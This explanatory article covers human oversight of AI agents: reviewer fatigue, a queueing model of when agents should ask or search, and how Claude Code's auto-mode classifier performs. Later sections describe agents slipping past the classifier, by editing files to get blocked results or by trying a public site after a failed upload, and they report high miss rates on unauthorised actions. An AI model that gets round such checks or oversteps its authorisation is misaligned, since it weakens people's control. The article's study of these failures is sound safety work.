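The curves differ more in where they start. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which he acknowledges is optimistic. The testers caught 17% at the start, less than the 20% his reviewer catches when exhausted. With reviewers like the testers, at least 83% of the danger would get through at any escalation rate. A better threshold would help them only a little, and finding out why they missed most of the early dangerous commands would matter more.

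Deliberate flooding of reviewers is also a known risk.

### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital staff have dealt with constant alarms from machines for much longer. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false, and in which intensive-care nurses had to respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, have attributed deaths to the resulting alarm fatigue.

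Software for doctors creates a similar problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

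If that 30% holds across the range, more reminders can mean fewer accepted reminders in total. Three reminders per visit would lead to more acceptances than two, but four would lead to fewer than three, and six to about 30% fewer than three. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. Turan's assumptions produced a similar peak, which here is implied by clinicians' behavior. But this evidence comes from differences between clinicians, not an experiment, and accepting a reminder isn't always the right decision.

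Ancker and colleagues also tested two common explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the following months. Acceptance fell when clinicians received many reminders at once or the same ones repeatedly. If the same is true of requests from agents, merging five questions about one task may help a reviewer more than cutting their total hours.

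Heavy load can delay responses to minor alarms more than responses to severe ones. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. In the two busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones within 132 seconds. They estimated that 100 extra alarms an hour would delay the response to a severe alarm by less than a second and to a minor one by about 21 seconds.

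The severe alarms made a different sound, so staff could recognize them without walking over. An engineer whose agents all ask in the same format has no such cue. The study also measured how quickly staff responded, not whether they responded correctly.

Even hospitals have no measured version of Turan's curve. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers lack evidence for exactly how fatigue varies with the number of alarms, and don't agree on how to measure fatigue.

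### When danger is rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even with unlimited time to look. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more in their own jobs when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Fifty of these showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the images the radiologists saw did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven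 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six.

Besides having a different share of cancers, the second setting was openly a study, and no patient's care depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful there, so it can't easily explain why they did better.

The main cause seems to be a change in how people decide, not in how well they see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies consistently find that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before they report one. They also stop searching sooner. Several studies find a stronger effect when people learn after each decision whether they were right. People who approve commands get similar feedback, because the command nearly always runs without trouble. *Low prevalence targets are primarily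 missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

The rare-target effect gives agents another reason to escalate selectively. Suppose a fleet attempts 12 dangerous actions in a week, and the reviewer misses dangerous cases at the same rates as in the mammogram example. One guard escalates 20 cases, ten of them dangerous. The reviewer misses about one and the guard has already let two through, so roughly three get past. Another guard escalates 1,200 cases, including all 12 dangerous ones. Only 1% of these cases are dangerous, so the reviewer misses between three and four. The second guard creates 60 times as much reading for a slightly worse result, even assuming the reviewer never gets tired.

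*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which examines planted test cases as a remedy, calls people's tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn", and the obvious remedies have mostly failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and these also led to more false alarms. Adding reviewers may not help much either, because people who see the same low rate of targets tend to make the same mistakes (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026).

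Long sessions do not always make people worse. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall as they read 200 women's images without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. They also got faster as they went, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and raised fewer false alarms.

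These experts set their own pace and took breaks when they chose, while a developer gets permission prompts in the middle of other work. The experts had also known for years how rare cancer is in screening, whereas Anthropic's testers had to learn during the session that nearly every prompt was harmless. That difference could explain why the testers' catch rate fell over time and the experts' didn't. An experiment could separate tiredness from expectation by giving some reviewers frequent dangerous commands throughout a long session.

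### Whether fewer requests would be enough

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of agents wears reviewers down, as well as the volume of requests, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, agents could solve only part of the problem by asking less.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more an industrial machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Similarly, a developer who only approves an agent's code may gradually lose the ability to judge it. Cutting the number of approvals would save the developer time but give them even less practice.

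Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to train the next version. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Training on those approvals could, without anyone intending it, produce agents that write more such plans, which people then read even less carefully. They present this as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent. A company could look for it by checking whether plans become easier to approve without becoming more accurate.

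The proposed remedies go well beyond sending fewer prompts. For important decisions, reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Agents could submit a finished unit of work for review instead of asking about each step. Organisations could enforce breaks, have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from approving quickly. Some of these measures take more of the reviewer's time, so they worsen the shortage of attention at first.

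Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine leaves the user to judge a document, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. The English mammogram readers show that people can do repetitive review well for hours, but they had specialist training and a task that changes little from year to year.

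An experiment with standing rules offers some direct support for the case against rationing prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, should ask about or must never do. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond the task than people who approved actions as they came up, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. They may have been inclined to say yes because the remaining prompts were about actions they had chosen to decide case by case, but having fewer prompts still didn't lead them to refuse more.

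A reviewer also needs enough information to make a decision. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to step in before a mistake spreads. Passi and Singh find that companies concentrate on the last condition, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. In one of their examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

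Passi and Singh also watched researchers in a biology laboratory test agents on ordinary data analysis. One agent, asked to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, used the speed of a single fly instead. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the error only when they went back over the agent's steps. A reviewer with only a minute to approve or refuse the result would have had no reason to refuse it.

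Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility for oversight. Builders should make it easy to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Organisations should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Otherwise the reviewer takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

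## When an agent should ask, search or keep working if others need the same person

An agent can sometimes find the answer to a question without asking a person. Suppose two coding agents work for the same developer. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The answer to either question may already be in the project's tests or old discussions. Searching takes time and may turn up nothing, but if one agent finds its answer, the other gets the developer's attention sooner.

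The lone agent's rule weighs asking against acting on a guess. Wang and colleagues, who use these two agents as an illustration, study agents that never guess. In their setting, an agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, search existing records for it, or work on the parts of its task that don't depend on it.

### The model

In the running example, a manager has delegated several purchases, each to its own agent. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. It also has independent work, which it can do without that fact, such as adding shipping to each supplier's price. A purchase is complete when its agent has finished the independent work and has the missing fact.

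In each time period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of work, or wait. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. After asking a question, an agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws its question if a search succeeds before the manager answers. A central controller makes all the decisions, including which question the manager answers next.

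The missing fact is in the records with probability p. If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. Every failed search makes it less likely that the fact is there at all, so after k failures the next search succeeds with probability:

pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the fifth about 4%.

The controller tries to minimise the expected total of four costs:

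| Cost | Symbol | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | w | In each period that a task remains unfinished |
| Search | c | With each search |
| Interruption | κ | With each question an agent sends, even if it later withdraws it |
| Answering | η | With each question the person answers |

Urgent tasks have a higher w, which Wang and colleagues call the *delay weight*.

The controller gains nothing by sending the manager questions in advance. At least one of the best policies sends no more than one new question per period, and only one that the manager would answer immediately if available. Sending a question earlier would not bring the answer any sooner, and it could interrupt the manager with a question that a search would have answered.

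### One agent with a person to itself

An agent with no other work left should search until it has failed a certain number of times, and then ask. After asking, it should continue to search while the person is away, as long as:

chance that the next search succeeds × (η + w ÷ a) > c

The expression in brackets is what a successful search saves, because the person doesn't have to answer and the agent avoids an expected wait of 1 ÷ a periods. If w and η are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a success saves 3, so another search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. With the search probabilities above, the fifth search is worthwhile but the sixth is not.

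An agent should accept more failed searches before asking when the cost of interrupting is higher. In the same example, it should ask at once if that cost is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. When the cost is low, the agent should ask first and search while it waits. When the cost is very high, it should search for longer than it would if it had already asked, because a successful search can still avoid the interruption.

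An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask early, but it can have more. Suppose w, κ and η are all 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The fact is in the records half the time, and a single search always finds it if it is there. The formulas of Wang and colleagues then give these expected costs:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

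If the agent searches first, the unit of work adds an average of 0.50 periods of delay. Half the time the search succeeds, and the agent needs another period to do the work. The other half of the time the search fails, and the agent does the work while waiting for an answer, so the work adds no delay.

When an agent has other work to do, asking first takes only 0.25 periods longer on average. If the person is available, the agent does that work while they answer. If not, the agent searches, and it needs an extra period for the work only if the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time overall. Having other work therefore makes it better to ask first, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

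In this example, the best first move changes only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. The effect is more common when agents can search repeatedly. Wang and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations of the probabilities. At every amount of work they tested, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the combinations.

### Questions an agent can take back

Some interfaces treat a question as a handoff, so an agent that asks has to stop searching and wait for a reply. That gives it a reason to delay asking while a search looks promising. In the example with one unit of work, an agent that can't search after asking should search first, at an expected cost of 3.60.

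An agent that can withdraw its question should ask first, which gives an expected cost of 3.55. It always sends a question but withdraws it a quarter of the time, so the person answers in 75% of cases. The other agent sends a question in half of cases, and the person answers every one. The extra interruptions and answers add 0.75 to the expected cost, but finishing sooner cuts it by 0.75 and searching less cuts it by another 0.05.

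That margin is thin, because the agent would do equally well by searching first if an interruption cost 1.1 instead of 1. The gains are larger when agents can search more than once. In those tests, letting agents withdraw questions lowered the total cost in every setting, by an average of 1.9% to 6.6% depending on how often searches succeeded and how much work there was. But in 19% to 40% of settings, it also increased the number of answers the person had to give.

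A team that judges its agents by how rarely they ask could therefore choose the worse design. Wang and colleagues recommend interfaces that let agents keep working and searching after they ask, and withdraw questions they have since resolved.

### Why a task's priority depends on the other tasks

Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents are waiting for a person, no score computed from one task alone always puts the right task first. A simple score based on a task's urgency and the chance that its agent will find the answer can therefore send the person to the wrong task.

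Their counterexample has three tasks with no independent work and a person who is always available. A search costs 0.01, and asking and answering cost 0.05 each. One search is enough to determine whether the records contain the fact.

| Task | Delay weight | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose first that only A and B are waiting. If the person answers A while B's agent searches, the first period costs 5 in delay and 0.11 in fees. B's search fails 90% of the time, and answering B in the second period then costs 1.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10, or 6.10. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, A's search fails only 25% of the time, but the second period then costs 4.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10, or about 6.14, so answering A first is slightly better.

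Now add C, which only the person can resolve. If A goes first, there is a 90% chance that B still needs an answer and C has to wait another period behind it. If B goes first, there is only a 25% chance that C has to wait behind A. C's delay weight is 0.5, so its expected weighted delay is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.325 higher if A goes first. This far outweighs A's earlier advantage of 0.035. The expected total is now 7.65 if A goes first and 7.36 if B does.

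A and B are the same in both situations, so a score computed from each task alone would rank them the same way in both and be wrong in one. B should go first in the second situation because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C.

Such reversals are rare, though. Wang and colleagues generated thousands of random three-task cases and kept 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks should clearly be answered first, with or without the third. Adding the third task reversed the order of the first two in 2.0% of these cases and changed which one the best policy answered first in 0.8%.

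Giving each task a score may work well for deciding which agent gets help. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, gave each robot in a fleet a score called a Whittle index, which is roughly the highest price at which an operator's help would still be worth buying. Operators helped the robots with the highest scores. In simulations, this came close to the best possible result, and computing the scores took millionths of a second. But a stuck robot in their model can't free itself, whereas an agent waiting for an answer may find it on its own.

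### The pairwise price of shared attention

Finding the best policy exactly is practical for only a few tasks. If a task can have up to two units of work left and up to five failed searches, and its question can be unsent, pending or resolved, it has 54 possible states. Four such tasks have about 8.5 million combined states, and ten have about 200 quadrillion. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues proved in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) that a similar problem, scheduling one operator's help so that a team of robots finishes as soon as possible, is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

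Wang and colleagues build an estimate from smaller problems that they can solve exactly. V_i is the lowest expected cost of task i if it has a person to itself. V_ij is the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The *pairwise price of shared attention* is the extra cost of sharing:

pairwise price = V_ij − V_i − V_j

Suppose two tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1. Neither has any work left, only the person can resolve them, and the person is available half the time (a = 1/2). The fees cancel out because they are the same whether or not the tasks share a person. If each task had its own person, both would wait two periods on average, and the delays would cost 8 and 2. If they share one, the person answers the heavier task first and the lighter one waits four periods on average, so the delays cost 8 + 4 = 12. The price is therefore 12 − 8 − 2 = 2. In simple cases like this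 one, the price is always the lower delay weight multiplied by 1 ÷ a.

The added loss from two agents needing the same person is lower if either agent might find its own answer. For A and B in the counterexample it is 6.10 − 4.10 − 1.10, or 0.90, and it would be 1 if no search could succeed. Independent work can also lower it, because a busy agent loses less by waiting. A single figure for the whole fleet would not reflect these differences between pairs.

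Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of a group of tasks by adding up the costs of the individual tasks and the prices of all the pairs. Ten tasks form 45 pairs. If each task has 54 states, the method requires solving problems with about 131,000 states in total.

### The policy and its guarantees

Each period, the controller uses this estimate to choose the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. A plan specifies which question to send, which one the person should answer if available, and whether each agent searches, works or waits. The controller carries out the plan and observes the result before choosing the next one. Wang and colleagues call this the Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP).

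The decision can be right even when the estimate is wrong. The estimate for A, B and C together is 7.70, although the true minimum is 7.36, and PCP still correctly puts B first. After the person answers one question, at most two remain, and the estimate is exact for two tasks.

PCP is therefore optimal whenever at most two tasks are still missing their fact. It is also optimal for any number of tasks if no search can succeed and none of those tasks has independent work left. In that case, the person should answer the questions in order of delay weight.

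If no search can succeed but the agents still have work, PCP costs at most twice the minimum. This is because every policy costs at least as much as finishing the remaining work, and at least as much as the queue for answers would if there were no work. PCP costs no more than the sum of these two lower bounds, which is at most twice the larger one.

Comparing agents only in pairs can miss a bottleneck. Suppose twelve agents with equal delay weights each have nine periods of work left and need one answer, and the person is always available. Any two agents can get their answers in time, so every pairwise price is zero, and answering now looks no better than answering later. But the person needs twelve periods to answer everyone. If the controller breaks ties by postponing, the first answer comes in period 8, and the total delay cost is 163 instead of the minimum of 114. PCP avoids this by answering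 a question whenever the options are tied.

PCP has no general guarantee while searches can still succeed. Wang and colleagues can bound its cost in a particular case, but computing the bound takes about as long as finding the best policy exactly. In the 815 cases they checked, the bound was typically 1.17 times the minimum cost, and PCP's actual cost never exceeded 1.019 times the minimum.

### Tests on simulated tasks

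The main test covered 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, small enough to compute the best policy for comparison. The *singleton policy* in the table is PCP with every pairwise price set to zero, so it values each task as if no other task needed the same person. The other three are common rules. Under "always ask", agents never search, and the most urgent question goes first. "Random-order ask" is the same but with questions in random order. Under "search once, then ask", each agent finishes its independent work, searches once, and asks if the search fails.

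| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case | PCP's average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Singleton | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask | 30.9% | 236% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% | 28.7% |
| Random-order ask | 58.8% | 331% | 30.6% |

Very little of the 18% to 31% saving comes from accounting for shared attention. The singleton policy doesn't account for it and is already within 1.24% of the minimum on average, so most of the saving comes from choosing well between searching, asking and working. The three rules are also crude, since two never use the records and the third delays even questions that a free person could answer immediately. A rule that let each agent search a sensible number of times before asking would have been a harder test.

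The price on the person's attention matters more when the search cost is high. In four-task cases with no independent work and the highest search cost, agents searched an average of 1.5 times per case under the singleton policy and 2.7 times under both PCP and the best policy. A successful search frees the person for other agents, a benefit the singleton policy doesn't count.

PCP's average saving over the singleton policy also grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48. Finding the best policy for 48 tasks isn't feasible, so nobody knows how close PCP comes to it. PCP took 44 milliseconds to make a decision for 48 tasks on a personal computer.

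### A purchasing study with language-model agents

Wang and colleagues then had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, carry out the tasks. In each task, the agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a time limit it didn't know. Its independent work was to pick out the current price quotes from a list that also contained drafts and outdated quotes, and calculate the full cost of each offer. A search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one of them stated the binding limit, and the others were decoys such as superseded versions and suppliers' recommendations. The model had to judge whether the documents established the limit.

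The policies decided when each agent searched, worked or asked, and a script stood in for the person. The study covered four settings, which combined a person who was always available or available a quarter of the time with searches that cost 0.1 or 1.5. Each policy handled the same ten cases per setting, with four equally urgent tasks in each case. These were the average costs:

| Availability | Search cost | PCP | Singleton | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
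|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The price of shared attention made a clear difference only in the last setting, where the person's time was scarce and searching was expensive. A first search had a 24% chance of success there. For an agent that has asked and has no other work, a successful search avoids an answer costing 0.5 and an average wait of four periods, so the search is worth 0.24 × 4.5, or 1.08. This is less than its cost of 1.5, and no agent searched under the singleton policy. But if three other agents are also waiting and only the person can help them, removing one question from the queue saves them another 12 periods in total. The search is then worth 0.24 × 16.5, or almost 4.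 Under PCP, agents searched 3.6 times per case and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

In that setting, PCP's average saving over the singleton policy was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a saving this variable from luck. The model's predicted saving of 9.4%, from 5,000 simulated cases, is better evidence.

The language model completed all 640 purchases correctly, recognised the binding limit in all 91 successful searches and rejected the documents from all 276 failed ones. Because it made no errors, the study followed the mathematical model exactly and provides little evidence about agents that misread documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the clear-cut documents produced this result. The study also involved no real person who could be slow, distracted or wrong.

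### Where the assumptions may fail

The central controller needs data on how much work each agent has left, how often its searches have failed and how urgent its task is. An organisation that runs all the agents could collect this, though few seem to have it ready. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees at Anthropic have had to build their own tools to see what their agents are doing. Simpler forms of central control already exist. According to Wang and colleagues, when staff are short, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate. Agents with different owners are harder to coordinate, because each owner gains by overstating the urgency of its own task.

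The controller also needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the person is available. Wang and colleagues tested PCP with one of these inputs wrong at a time. Its average cost rose from 0.10% above the minimum to at most 0.74%, although the worst single case reached 10.3%. When the availability estimate was 0.2 too low, the singleton policy did slightly better than PCP. The singleton policy ignores congestion and so asks too many questions, but the low estimate probably offset this by increasing the expected wait, which leads to more searching. The tests didn't cover several inputs being wrong together, or errors that differ between tasks.

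In the model, a late answer only causes delay, because agents do nothing while they wait that could turn out to be wrong. Real agents often carry on with a guess. For *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while agents worked. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents without a clear goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning the goal 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it 70% of the way through made no difference. Information about input data, such as which file to use, still helped until about halfway. When it arrived 90% of the way through, agents did worse than if they had never received it (25% against 33%).

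A controller for agents that guess would therefore have to set the penalty for waiting according to what is missing. It could hold back a question about a data source for a while, but should send one about the goal almost immediately. The agents that Gulati and colleagues tested didn't time their questions this way unprompted. In 300 sessions with three models from 2025, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the task. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

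The model also assumes that people always answer correctly, however many questions they have already dealt with. Turan criticises designers of approval systems for assuming that a reviewer is always available and always reliable. Wang and colleagues drop only the assumption of availability. This matters for their advice on withdrawing questions, because withdrawing them can increase both interruptions and answers. In the earlier example, a 10% rise in the penalty for an interruption was enough to cancel the benefit. If people answer less carefully as questions pile up, the harm from the extra questions could outweigh the time they save.

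PCP assumes that the person's availability is random in each period and doesn't depend on the period before. In practice, people come and go in sessions. Suppose a period is an hour and the developer works eight hours a day, so that a is about 0.33. Under the model, the expected wait for any question is then about three hours. But a question at 10 AM may get an answer within minutes, while one at 6 PM waits until the next morning. An agent should be more inclined to ask just before the developer leaves and to search overnight, but PCP treats both times alike.

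PCP also plans for a fixed set of tasks, with no new ones arriving. That may suit a person running a few agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. But with three or four tasks, pricing shared attention saved only about 1% on average. It saved much more with 48 tasks, but a person with that many agents is likely to receive new questions all day.

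PCP's prices would be too low if new tasks kept arriving. In the earlier example of a reviewer at 90% utilisation who takes cases in order of arrival, one more case delays the others by 4.5 hours in total, and all of that delay falls on cases that arrive after it. A price based only on the tasks already waiting would leave out this delay, so agents would probably ask too often. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models escalations as a continuous stream shared among several reviewers, and concludes that an organisation can't set its escalation rules separately from its staffing. In that model, however, the rules fix how many cases arrive, and agents can't reduce the number by finding answers themselves.

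Finally, each task in the model is missing a different fact. If ten agents all needed to know which time zone defines a business day, PCP would treat this as ten questions, though one reply would answer them all.

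## Settling cases before they reach a person

One reply can serve all ten agents if the system that collects their questions detects that they are the same. The system can show the reviewer one copy of the time-zone question, send the reply to every agent that asked, and save it for the next agent that does. In the earlier example of a reviewer who receives 18 cases an hour and can handle 20, removing three duplicates an hour cuts the average time to resolve a case, including the wait, from 30 minutes to 12.

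Merging questions also spreads mistakes. If nine agents are writing sales reports and the tenth is preparing a payroll for another country, the shared reply may be wrong for the tenth, so the reviewer needs to see which tasks a merged question covers.

### Standing rules

An organisation can use a standing rule to settle a question before any agent asks it. One that uses Claude Code can list the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, so that Anthropic's automated check stops blocking routine work there. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for the company's own agents, which can reach expected web destinations, can't reach forbidden ones, and need approval for unfamiliar ones.

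Some rules depend on where an agent acts. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents can read files and edit the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computation. They must also ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an agent that edited its own configuration could give itself more permissions.

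*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out that rules telling an agent to ask save the reviewer no time, since every case they cover still goes to a person. Rules that allow actions do save time, which tempts people to write them too broadly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything.

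*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving agents more authority one type of action at a time. Hundreds of successful service restarts show nothing about whether an agent can safely replace passwords.

### How auto mode checks an action

Because nobody can write a rule for every command, Claude Code's auto mode has a language model review actions that the rules don't settle. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, ignoring any that would allow arbitrary programs. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project folder, apart from some protected files. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model, or classifier.

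Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second reasons through the same case and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

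| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The miss rate is based on only 52 real unwanted actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate check scans the files and web pages before the agent reads them.

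By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems, sending sensitive data outside, and running code straight from the internet. A user can authorise some of these, but only by asking for them specifically. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do.

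After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the person for approval again. Approving the action turns auto mode back on. If the agent has no person to ask, the action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the classifier could mistake the agent's instructions for the user's own wishes. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, as well as the sub-agent's actions and final report.

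### Fewer interruptions and less harm

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable feature in OpenAI's coding agent, in which a separate agent takes over approvals at the edge of a restricted environment. OpenAI reports that this agent stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does and approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

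Reviewers' free time grows less than ninefold, though. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so some of the longer stretches may come from guessing. People also still have to review the agents' finished work, and users at businesses that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 from 0 to 10 and judge how explicitly the user had asked for it. Ratings of 7 or more, for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious.

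The comparison depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged many more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would look low even if it caused as much harm overall. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in either group. The controlled trial with professional testers avoids this problem, but its planted commands were clearly dangerous.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

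When auto mode launched, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) soon tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 prompts about deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up build files. The purpose was always clear, but the prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the setting was.

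The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts. Of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, auto mode stopped 27 and let 115 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions. Anthropic's 17% measures something different:

| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
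| Unauthorised actions | 52, from employees' real sessions | 142, from deliberately ambiguous prompts |
| Who identified them | Employees who refused them, or a later review | Claude Opus, with human checks |
| What counts as a miss | The classifier allows the action | The action runs, even if the classifier never reviews it |
| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% |

The definition explains part of the gap. Judging from the counts, 51 of the 115 misses were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Agents often edited a file to get the same result when the usual command-line tool was missing. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it did review, or 70.3%.

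The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining difference between the two results. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Their test measures how auto mode handles hard cases, but not how often such cases occur in normal work.

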